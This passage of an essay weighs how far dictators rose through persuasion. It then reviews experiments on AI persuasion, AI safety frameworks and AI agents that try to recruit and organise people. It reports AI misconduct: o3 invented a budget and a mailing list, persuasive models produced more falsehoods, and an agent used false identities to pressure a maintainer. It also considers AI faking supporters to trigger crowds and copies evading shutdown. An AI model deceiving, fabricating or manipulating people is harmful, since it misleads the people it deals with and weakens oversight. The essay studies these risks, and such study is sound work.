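The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than we usually think. If our ancestors had believed whatever they heard, others would have exploited them until listening to anyone was no longer worthwhile. He thinks we evolved to protect ourselves by comparing a claim with what we already believe and asking whether the person making it is competent and means us well.

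On this view, propaganda fails when it tells people things they are unwilling to accept, especially if they don't trust the source. Successful demagogues mostly say what their audiences already think. Mercier draws on the historian Ian Kershaw, who found that Nazi propaganda worked when it built on beliefs Germans already held and achieved little when it went against them. For example, the regime never persuaded most Germans that murdering disabled people was right.

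Mercier would expect Selb and Munzert's results and the failure of anti-Semitic radio in places with little anti-Semitism. Other results are harder for him to explain. Coughlin's broadcasts reduced support for Roosevelt, whom most voters had chosen four years earlier. Mercier could answer that Coughlin's listeners had good reason to trust him, because he had once supported Roosevelt. German radio also shifted votes within five weeks in 1933, though perhaps by winning over undecided voters.

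Children are a clearer exception. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that Germans who grew up under the Nazis were markedly more anti-Semitic decades later than Germans born earlier or later. The Nazis had taught these children at school and in youth groups for years, and few adults dared to contradict the lessons. But the teaching seems to have worked best where anti-Semitism was already common.

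I think Mercier is mostly right about adults who strongly disagree with what they are hearing. But this protects us less than it seems, because a leader doesn't need to convert his opponents. In Rwanda, 14 to 17 per cent of adult Hutu men were enough to carry out a genocide. If RTLM brought in a tenth of them, it may have done so entirely by encouraging those already inclined to kill.

### What happens when a leader dies

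The studies of speeches and radio measure how a leader's words affect an audience. They don't show whether it matters who the leader is once he has power. Germany or the Soviet Union might have followed much the same course under someone else.

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether national leaders affect economic growth, using 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accidents after the Second World War. The timing of such deaths, unlike that of an election defeat or a coup, usually has nothing to do with the economy. If leaders make no difference, a country's growth should not change more around these deaths than at other times.

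Jones and Olken found that national leaders affect economic growth. They estimated that replacing a leader with one who was one standard deviation better would raise annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which after ten years would make the economy about 16 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. The effect was concentrated in autocracies, particularly those where no party or parliament restrained the leader, and they found no clear effect in democracies.

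The study's main weakness for this question is that it measures economic growth, which is very different from mass killing. A leader's death can also disrupt a country regardless of who takes over, although Jones and Olken looked at periods of several years so that a brief shock would matter less. The result does show that two people in the same powerful office can produce very different outcomes. It doesn't show whether the more successful leaders were better speakers.

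In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken studied nearly 300 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, about one in five of which succeeded. Politics affects whether someone tries to kill a leader, but success often depends on luck. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall earlier than planned, 13 minutes before a bomb there killed eight people.

Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on institutions. The evidence on war was weaker. Assassinations seemed to make small conflicts worse, and there were some signs that they helped end large ones.

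Comparing successful assassinations with failed attempts can't show how much of the difference comes from the deaths, because a dictator who survives may arrest his opponents and make democracy less likely than if nobody had attacked him. The number of successful attempts is also small, so a few unusual countries could affect the estimate. Still, both studies by Jones and Olken are evidence against the idea that coordination explains everything and leaders are interchangeable. A leader's choices matter most where thousands of officials will carry them out and nobody can overrule him.

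### Charisma that followers confer

The sociologist Max Weber distinguished three reasons people accept someone's authority as legitimate: the law gives that person an office, people have always obeyed whoever held that position, or they believe the person is extraordinary. He called the third kind charismatic authority.

By his definition, charisma depends on how followers regard the leader, whether or not he has an unusual gift. They also expect him to prove himself. Followers eventually desert a prophet whose miracles stop or a general who keeps losing, unless the leader has turned their devotion into something more durable, such as salaried posts and rules of succession. This can take a while. When Nongqawuse's predictions failed during the Xhosa cattle-killing, many believers blamed their neighbours rather than her.

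Weber's account of charisma is circular as an explanation if we call someone charismatic because people follow him and then say they follow him because he is charismatic. To avoid this, we need a case where people came to admire a leader for some reason unrelated to their own politics.

The French army accidentally created a natural experiment on a leader's influence. In early 1916 General Philippe Pétain commanded the defence of Verdun, which made him a national hero. The army rotated its regiments through the battle. About half happened to serve there under him, and many of the rest fought there under another general. In 1940 Pétain became the head of the Vichy government, which collaborated with Nazi Germany.

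Julia Cagé and colleagues (2023) asked in *Heroes and Villains* whether having served under Pétain made people more willing to follow him into collaboration. French regiments recruited locally, so the researchers could compare the home towns of men who had served under him at Verdun with those of men who hadn't. In a declassified list of more than 90,000 collaborators, the towns whose men had served under Pétain had about 7 per cent more collaborators, including people who joined fascist parties or fought for Germany.

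Pétain's influence on these towns came from a reputation he had earned a quarter of a century earlier, not from eloquence, and the soldiers' families and neighbours may have admired him too. But the effect was small in absolute terms. France had about 40 million people, so 7 per cent more collaborators means roughly one extra for every 6,000 inhabitants. The list may also have missed many collaborators, and because the study compares towns, it can't show that the old soldiers themselves collaborated.

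Pétain's reputation also did its damage while he was governing. He had been a hero since 1916, but his admirers had no Vichy regime to serve until 1940.

### Working towards the Führer

A dictator's subordinates may do what he wants before he asks for it. Kershaw called this "working towards the Führer", a phrase he took from a February 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, an official in the Prussian agriculture ministry. Willikens said that Hitler could hardly order everything he intended to carry out, and that everyone had a duty to work towards him along the lines he would wish.

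In Kershaw's account, Hitler disliked paperwork and often avoided settling disputes between his subordinates. He set broad goals, such as removing the Jews from Germany, and left others to work out what they meant. Ambitious officials competed to guess his wishes. He tended to reward the more radical proposals, so policy became more extreme. Some people took part for less ideological reasons. A doctor could gain a colleague's job, or a shopkeeper could get rid of a Jewish competitor, while claiming to serve Hitler's vision.

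The murder of disabled children is one of Kershaw's examples. A father wrote to Hitler asking for permission to have his severely disabled baby killed. The office that handled such letters, which wanted more influence, brought the request to Hitler. He agreed, and authorised the office to deal with similar cases. Officials and doctors then turned this authorisation into a programme that killed thousands of children.

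Kershaw's thesis helps explain how one man with irregular working habits could affect so many lives. Hitler's subordinates planned the details because he controlled their careers and they thought they knew what he wanted, so he did not have to persuade each participant. His speeches helped them know which direction to take, but a civil servant would have had no reason to act on the same words from a beer-hall speaker who held no office.

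This is an interpretation of documents, and nobody has quantified it. Hitler also gave direct orders on the matters he cared about most, including the invasions of Poland and the Soviet Union. Subordinates who compete to please a leader can also harm him, as Putin's advisers did when they told him what he wanted to hear about Ukraine.

### Words, channels, organisation and office

The studies measure different things, so nobody can combine their results into a single percentage for how much persuasion mattered, but they do suggest an order of importance. Holding public office probably mattered most in the cases that killed millions, because it brought control of the other advantages. When Hitler became chancellor, he gained control of the radio, the police and a civil service whose members wanted to please him. In Rwanda the extremists controlled the government, which made their promise that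 killers would go unpunished believable.

Organisation comes next. It multiplied the effect of Rwandan radio on the militias, and it gave Hitler something to bargain with before he held office. The conservatives around Hindenburg would not have needed him if his party had not won a third of the vote. Control of a channel can also matter a good deal. German radio's effect reversed suddenly when control of it changed. But Coughlin could not turn his enormous audience into power.

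Persuasion on its own had the smallest effect in these studies. Taking two points off a rival's vote can matter in a close election, and a tenth of the participants in a genocide is a terrible number of people, but neither result suggests that a speaker could mobilize a country by words alone. The stronger version of the argument from dictators, that they succeeded mainly through rhetoric, therefore looks wrong. All of this evidence fits the weaker version, that they succeeded by getting other people to act.

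The ranking could change if studies also covered persuasion in private. Every study described here concerns a speaker addressing a mass audience, but Hitler became chancellor after private meetings with a handful of politicians. If Papen had trusted him a little less in January 1933, Hitler might never have controlled the radio or the police. Nobody has measured how much depends on a leader's ability to win over the few people who can give him an office, and too few such conversations are on record to compare them the way economists compare villages.

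## How persuasive AI systems are compared with people

Experimenters can assign some people to talk with an AI and others with a skilled human, then compare how far each group changes its mind. They can't do this with private meetings like the ones that made Hitler chancellor, which left few records and can't be repeated. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that make this comparison, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people.

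In the first three experiments, people recruited online rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages, usually for about 14 minutes, with a partner who argued for that position, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

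The people compared with the AI included ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championship level. The experts could choose their issues and research them beforehand, practised for hours, and could win bonuses of £1,000. A later experiment added 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations each.

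In the first two experiments, the AI moved people by about 14 points on average. The champion debaters moved them 6 points less, and no individual human did better than the AI. The canvassers moved people by about 7 points, also about 6 points less than the AI.

The researchers then gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results, and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The coached debaters were still about 4 points behind.

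### What happened when the AI had to slow down

The researchers also handicapped one version of the AI by making it wait about a minute and a half before each message and write only about as much as a debater did.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before each message | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached champion debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
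| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 | – |

The slowed AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of such claims strongly predicted how far people changed their minds. After accounting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

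Each extra fact may persuade people a little more, though this evidence doesn't prove it. Alternatively, a reader given more arguments may be more likely to find one that appeals to them, or a long list may make the case look strong. In each of these explanations, the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more material in the same time.

So the AI was superhuman in speed. Sentence for sentence, it was about as persuasive as a coached champion, which is within the range of capable people, but it wrote so quickly that a whole conversation with it was more persuasive than one with any of the human experts. This counts against the view, described earlier, that AI persuaders might surpass people only by holding more conversations at once. An AI with human-level skill could also surpass these experts within a single conversation by writing faster.

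Part of that advantage came from the chat system, which did not let human persuaders paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. Speaking instead of typing would also help them. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, a person could say nearly 240 words in the 95 seconds a debater took to produce 54, and an AI that talked much faster than that would be hard to follow. The dictators mostly spoke to their audiences, and an advantage in typing might not carry over to a rally or a private meeting.

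However, the handicap may have hidden some of the AI's skill. The researchers had told it to persuade with information, which may be a poor strategy within a 55-word limit. An older experiment also suggests that speed doesn't fully explain AI's persuasiveness. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models*, showed 4,955 Americans short written arguments about vaccine mandates, deportations and election rigging. Professional political consultants wrote some of the arguments, and GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, wrote others. GPT-4's arguments moved readers two or three points further on average, even though writing quickly gave it no advantage in this format. It had a clear advantage only on positions associated with the American right, so the consultants may have been weak on those topics.

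### Donations and petitions

People can agree with a stranger on a survey without giving anything up, so in their fourth experiment the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

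People who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, so the AI was more than three times as effective. It persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated larger amounts. The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage because they had to type, whereas fundraisers usually talk to people in person. The donations also came from a windfall that people had just received, which is easier to part with than savings.

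In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions on topics like nuclear disarmament, child poverty and democratic reform. They recruited 14,779 British adults and counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by about 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another. Earlier studies of human canvassers and messaging campaigns mostly found effects of this size or smaller, but those studies differed so much that the comparison is rough.

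The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had disagreed with the petition, but it got signatures mainly from people who already supported it. A political movement needs to get supporters to act more urgently than it needs to change opponents' minds, because most of its possible recruits are sympathisers who have done nothing yet. The Rwandan radio station RTLM may also have worked mostly by encouraging people who were already inclined to kill.

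Having the AI focus on facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. Asking people to plan when and how they would act got more signatures, and combining all the strategies got the most. However, even the worst strategy raised signing by 16 points and the best by 24, so the choice of strategy made less difference than having the conversation at all.

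Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how well a version of the AI changed opinions and how well it persuaded people to sign. They conclude that studies of opinions may predict behavior poorly. This seems sensible, but the evidence is limited. They compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, and the eight had such similar effects on signing that a moderate correlation would have been hard to detect.

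### What makes a model more persuasive

If larger models were always much more persuasive, companies might create a superhuman persuader just by continuing to build larger models. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how model size affects persuasion. They had 19 models argue about 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from adults in Britain. The largest model took tens of thousands of times more computing to train than the smallest.

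The best models of the time had a persuasive effect of roughly 10 points, and each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points. At that rate, training a model with 100 times as much computing would add only about 3 points.

Post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more than model size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. The researchers also built a *reward model*, a second AI that predicts how much a message will change the reader's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one that the reward model scored highest. This added 2.3 points to the roughly 7-point effect of open models, but much less to that of commercial ones. With the reward model choosing its replies, a model small enough to run on a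 laptop could be as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o.

Persuasiveness also depended on the model's instructions. A model told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling stories helped less than giving facts, and appealing to the reader's moral values made the AI less persuasive than the simple instruction did. Information about the individual reader added only about 0.4 points. This is evidence against the idea that an AI will find the one argument that overwhelms a particular person, at least when it has only a survey response and some demographic details.

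Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with all these advantages would move people by about 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26 points. That is a large change for a conversation of about nine minutes, but many opponents would remain opposed. For example, someone who began at 20 out of 100 and moved by 26 points would end at 46, just below the midpoint.

The most persuasive settings also produced more falsehoods. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, fact-checking rated 62 per cent of its claims as accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. It seems to have kept making claims after running out of accurate ones. The false claims probably weren't what made it persuasive, because when the researchers told another model to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers,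 also said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than truth.

In the contest with the debaters, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false. This counts against Mercier's view that people are good at protecting themselves from misinformation. He could reply that they had little reason to be careful, since being wrong about British policy in a survey had no consequences for them.

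### Persuading people who had money at stake

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment, in which 1,242 people were recruited for an online quiz with two possible answers to each question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so being misled cost them money. Most of them chatted with a partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. For each question, the software secretly told the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

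Quiz takers chose the answer Claude promoted 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for human partners. The difference was small when the partner was telling the truth (89 against 85 per cent), partly because there was little room for improvement. It was larger when the partner was lying, with quiz takers choosing the wrong answer 46 per cent of the time with Claude and 35 per cent with a person. Some of them would have got those questions wrong anyway, so these figures overstate how many people were fooled, but the gap between Claude and the human partners is still informative.

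Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on, while the human partners' influence did not. Liu and colleagues think people complied less once they found the AI unreliable. Losing people's trust within ten questions would be a serious problem for someone who wants followers for years. But Claude was instructed to mislead people about half the time, and a more strategic persuader would tell the truth until a lie was worth the risk.

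Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude did better because it expressed more conviction, but the experiments with debaters don't support this. In those experiments, the AI used fewer emphatic words than its human rivals, and adjusting for this difference did not reduce its advantage. Confidence may matter more in a quiz, where the partner has to sound as if they know the answer, than in an argument about policy, where facts may matter more.

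### Voters in three countries

Late in 2025, Rand and other researchers published experiments from the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 people in the American experiment reported how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two.

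The chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already preferred the candidate being promoted, and had a larger effect on people who had opposed that candidate. The Canadian and Polish results were similar. Policy arguments worked better than praise for the candidate's character. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more false claims, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

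The AI persuaded these participants even though they knew it would try to. Recognising an AI therefore does little to protect people, at least those who have agreed to talk to it. But the effect was modest. Rand told Scientific American that people moved by "a couple of percentage points", which he said was still substantially more than one would expect from ordinary campaign advertising.

A direct comparison with advertising was less favourable to the AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment on three political issues, in which some people watched a real campaign advert of 30 to 60 seconds and others talked to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It found practically no difference in persuasiveness between the two. This conflicts with Rand's remark, perhaps because views about a presidential candidate are unusually hard for adverts to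 shift, or because some adverts are much better than others. Either way, whether an AI is more persuasive than people depends on which people it is compared with and whether they can use pictures and music.

### How long the effects last

A dictator's supporters have to stay loyal for years, so it matters how quickly these effects fade. In the longest follow-up, participants in the contest with the debaters and canvassers answered the same questions again in September 2026.

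| What the researchers measured | Delay | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions after talking to GPT-4o in the 19-model study | 1 month | – | 36–42% of the original effect |
| Opinions after talking to an AI in the contest | 5–10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Opinions after talking to a human persuader in the contest | 5–10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero |
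| Donations after talking to an AI | About 4.5 months | 21 pence | Too small to detect |

The AI changed opinions for longer than the human persuaders did, but only about a seventh of its effect remained. Even that is a little surprising after one short conversation about a policy. The lasting change also shows that people hadn't just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

An AI could talk to the same person again before the effect of the first conversation wore off. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up over months, whether each conversation only restores the effect of the last, or whether people get bored. The quiz results suggest that influence can shrink with repetition, but they came from a single session with a partner who often lied.

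Reaching people may be harder than persuading them. Giving each of 50 million adults one 14-minute conversation would take nearly 12 million hours. Human canvassers would cost about £1.6 billion at the £140 an hour that the researchers paid, whereas an AI would probably cost only pence per conversation. But the 50 million people would have to agree to take part. The researchers paid participants in almost all of these experiments, and most people hang up on canvassers who call without offering payment.

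### What the sceptics got right

The economist Bryan Caplan has answered fears about AI persuasion by remarking that words do not work that way. The experiments support him if he means that no speech can make people do whatever the speaker wants. The best AI persuaders moved people part of the way on issues few of them had thought hard about, and most of the change was gone within a year. These effects are nothing like those of the hypnotic AI at the upper end of the forum writer's scale of persuasion. But Caplan is wrong about typed conversations if he means that they hardly change anyone's mind, or that an AI couldn't be more persuasive in them than an expert.

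In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make a more precise prediction, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They had seen earlier tests in which people lost nothing by changing their minds, or in which the AI persuaded people to give a bonus to charity, and they pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily. By that standard, the newer experiments with petitions and donations don't contradict their prediction either, since giving 21 pence of a windfall to Save the Children, for example, doesn't harm the giver.

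The quiz comes closer to testing the prediction, because wrong answers cost people money and Claude was better than humans at getting them to choose those answers. The test is imperfect because the sums were small and the human partners had a financial incentive but no special training. The quiz takers also thought they were acting in their own interest, since Claude had misled them about which answer was right. But most fraud works this way, and if deception counts, the prediction already looks doubtful for small stakes. It hasn't been tested in cases where people would lose their savings, freedom or life.

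Researchers may never be able to test directly whether an AI can recruit people into a violent movement, because no ethics committee would approve the experiment. An AI's success at getting people to sign a petition is very weak evidence that it could get them to join such a movement. People who join an uprising risk prison or death, which is far more than they risk by signing a petition, and they have to believe that enough others will turn up.

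Small average effects are only partly reassuring, because a movement recruits from the extremes of a population and these experiments measure its average. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would do something drastic after talking to a persuasive AI. An experiment with 6,923 people would have only an even chance of including such a person, and the researchers might not notice if it did. An AI that talked to 50 million people would reach about 5,000 of them. The rate of one in 10,000 is invented, and the true rate could be zero.

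The results make one premise of the argument from dictators more plausible, that an AI could get people to act as effectively as the dictators did. AI can already beat expert human persuaders in short typed conversations with strangers, and it can get some people who agree with it to take a small action. But the dictators' early supporters gave up much more than a small action requires, and they usually knew the people who recruited them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts.

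### How safety frameworks treat persuasion

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first version, in 2023, had four categories, including persuasion. A model would reach the "high" level if it could write as persuasively as someone able to change a whole country, such as a top politician. It would reach the "critical" level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI won't be better than trained people at something close to this.

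In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories its safety framework tracks, so the framework no longer committed it to measure how persuasive each new model was before release. OpenAI said it would instead deal with the risk through measures such as rules for how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of customers who run influence operations. These measures address the most likely misuse, but they apply only to OpenAI's own products. A reward model has made a small open model as persuasive as GPT-4o, and anyone could use the same method without a company being able to stop them. The strongest evidence that AI can beat expert persuaders came after OpenAI had removed the category.

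Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if somebody could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The experiments described here all involved low stakes, so they can't show whether any model has reached that threshold. But they suggest that a test that measures only changes of opinion could miss a model that was good at getting sympathisers to act.

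The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers who sign it agree to assess in their most capable models. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary but gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code covers manipulation of large populations and of people who make high-stakes decisions. The latter would include private persuasion of the kind that made Hitler chancellor. OpenAI signed the code about three months after it stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its own framework.

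## Whether AI systems can organise people as well as persuade them

If an AI persuades a thousand people to sign a petition, they still don't know one another, have no jobs to do, and can forget the cause by the next day. Hitler and Lenin had organisations that turned supporters into people who could take over a government. Building one involves at least five tasks:

- recruiting people
- dividing the labour among them
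- making them aware of one another, so that each can rely on the others to act
- keeping members from leaving or betraying the group
- surviving opponents who try to stop it

AI agents have recruited small numbers of people, given some of them work, and introduced others to one another. There is very little evidence that an AI can hold a group together, and nobody seems to have documented an AI-led group that survived serious opposition.

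### Recruiting volunteers

AI Digest runs AI Village, a project in which several AI agents each have a computer and internet access, and share a chat. Kokotajlo came up with the idea, according to AI Village's *Season 1 Recap*, and the first agents raised about $2,000 for charity. In 2025, with a nudge from the staff, the agents chose the harder goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person.

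AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* describes how four AI agents tried to organise an event. OpenAI's model o3 was supposed to find a venue, but it invented a budget and emailed only one place. Another agent started negotiating with a venue, then learned that it cost $7,500. Staff eventually told the agents to give up and pick a park. o3 also invented a mailing list of 93 people, and all four agents spent four days looking for it, although several humans told them it had never existed.

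The staff supplied someone to livestream the event, and one of the agents found a host, Larissa Schiavo, by asking on Twitter. Twenty-three people came. Schiavo, in *PRIMARY HOPE*, says that most were people she knew, including her boss and her fiancé, or others interested in AI safety. She had volunteered out of curiosity. When she saw that the agents had listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE", she felt flattered, though she doubted that they had meant to flatter her.

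AI Digest repeated the exercise with newer models in June 2026, this time giving the agents $1,000 and a week of Schiavo's time. She found the venue, signed the rental agreement and did the shopping. According to AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), more than 70 people accepted the online invitation, some after AI Digest promoted the event in its newsletter, but only 15 came. An AI wrote that account, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes.

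About four months earlier, agents had tried to recruit volunteers to clean up parks in New York and San Francisco. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, which is also machine-written, reports that 13 people signed up. Nobody answered the agents' formal requests, but an article they had written about why parks get dirty attracted at least one volunteer. A woman called Alice offered to publicise the project, brought her own group, and cleaned a park in Philadelphia without waiting for the planned event. The agents' documents listed an address about three miles from the New York park until one agent noticed the mistake.

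Twenty-three people is a decent turnout for an organiser with no money, no local contacts and no voice. But the agents asked very little of people, and they mostly attracted those already interested in AI. Results from two parties also can't show whether newer models recruit better, because the first party benefited from novelty. The staff say they usually intervene very little, and AI Digest's *How the AI Village works* mentions a message at the start of each goal and perhaps one to four more each week. In these projects, though, people outside the chat did much of the work.

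### Hiring people and dividing the work

An AI with money can pay people instead of persuading them. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, advertises itself as a place where AI agents can hire humans. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people have signed up, by the platform's own count.

There are far fewer jobs than workers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports 303 listings on 20 February, which had attracted about 51,000 applications. Customers had posted 99 of them through software instead of the website, which both people and AI agents can do. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) reports that 779 listings asked for work on 31 May, of which 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot and 676 as coming from a human. These labels are unreliable,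 since nearly every listing in February was labelled "human", including all 99 posted through software. So nobody knows how many of these jobs an AI posted on its own initiative. Two rival sites had a total of one listing.

The number of sign-ups still suggests that many people would consider working for an employer they know nothing about. This could weaken the protection that Kevin Kelly sees in a villain's need for helpers. Someone an AI hires to photograph a building or deliver a parcel can't object to a plan they have never heard of. But each task has to look innocent, and the payments leave records.

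Longer jobs need management. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco under an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired people, but it made scheduling mistakes and placed large orders the shop didn't need. Fortune (2026) adds that Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs the two full-time workers and guarantees their pay, so taking the job is much safer for them than relying on an AI to pay them.

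The AI Village agents did not always divide work well, even among themselves. On the day of the 2026 party, two of them wrote the same guide for Schiavo's helpers, and similar duplication happened several times. One agent kept going silent when it was supposed to speak to the audience. Schiavo did let the agents direct her, and asked them to put instructions for running the show at the top of her to-do list. She and Alice helped the agents roughly as Feng Yunshan helped the rebel Hong Xiuquan, whose society Feng built in the hills of Guangxi. No experiment has tested whether an AI could direct thousands of people, which would require layers of managers between them and the AI.

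### Letting people know who else will join

People often want to do something together but don't know that others want to as well. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes an attempt to solve this at a month-long gathering in California. The organisers set up 239 personal AI agents, which learned what their owners wanted and negotiated with one another about whom to introduce. The agents found 9,688 possible connections and suggested 572. People started chatting in 147 of these cases, about a quarter.

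One participant told an agent that they wanted to organise a trip to the coast. The agent mentioned this to other people's agents, and someone who heard about it that way posted the plan and formed a group.

The organisers wrote this account of their own project, and the participants were technology enthusiasts who already lived near one another. Some agents invented details about their owners. But Cosmos Institute proposes a next step that could matter more than introductions. People could tell their agents what they would do if enough others joined them, such as host a dinner if six people would come, or move to a town if 100 others would.

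These conditions are the thresholds in Granovetter's model. In his second square, only the instigator riots, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to go first. Suppose all 100 people told an AI how many others they would need. Nobody needs more than 99, so the AI could truthfully announce that all of them would join if each expected the rest to. If they believed it, all 100 would act, though the AI had not changed anyone's opinion or threshold. The same announcement would work in a square where everyone except the instigator needed 50 others. When people join one at a time, a crowd stops growing at the first size where nobody else is ready to join, but an AI that knew every threshold could bring it straight to the largest size at which every participant's threshold is met.

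Conditional promises would also help people who wanted to stop obeying a ruler, since each could promise to stop only if enough others did. La Boétie's remedy, that people stop obeying together, fails without some way of making such promises. Nobody has tried conditional promises on a dangerous project, where people would have to trust the AI with a secret that could send them to prison.

An AI could also lie about who else has joined. If the second square were an online forum, one convincing fake participant would be enough. The instigator and the fake would make two, which would bring in the two people with a threshold of 2, and the rest would follow. A 2026 paper in *Science* warns that swarms of AI personas could simulate a consensus this way by posing as many independent people, but it can't show how many people they would move. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that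 an AI agent had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused to give in.

Fake supporters are most useful where nobody has to appear in person. They can make an opinion look popular, which may be enough to change what people say or how they vote. But if an AI invents most of a demonstration's supporters, the real people who turn up will see that few others came, and they may not believe the next announcement.

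### Loyalty and opposition

Employers and movements both need to stop people from quitting, shirking or informing on them. Customers on RentAHuman try to do this by demanding proof. YeckehZaare found that 37 per cent of the listings required photographs and 31 per cent required proof of the worker's identity. Of the listings with an agent or bot label, 75 per cent asked for physical work, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55 per cent of the others. But the labelled listings came from only 20 account names, and YeckehZaare chose the comparison after seeing the data.

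Proof of this kind shows that someone did a task, but it doesn't make them loyal. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that one of Luna's employees was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna first suggested a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after more guidance from the company.

The best evidence that people can be loyal to an AI comes from GPT-4o, which had no known plan to win them over. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users campaigned to keep the old model, and within days the company brought it back for paying customers. Some users also spread GPT-4o's personas by posting text that others could paste into their own chatbots to call up a similar character. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggested that such an AI might act as a rallying point for people unhappy with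 the way things are, without directing them. The commenter's impression, based only on posts they had seen, was that most people who say they love a chatbot are older and about four-fifths are women.

The campaign shows that people will act together on behalf of an AI, at least when this takes little more than writing angry posts. But there is no evidence that an AI has kept followers who expected to go to prison. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite the protests.

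A company or government can remove an AI leader this way with a single decision. On the day of the AI Village's 2026 party, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5, one of the organisers, because of an American export control order. The other agents carried on with the materials it had helped to build. But nobody was trying to stop the party, and a government that wanted to could have suspended the other agents too, unless they had copies running somewhere it couldn't reach.

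### Forecasts of harm without a leader

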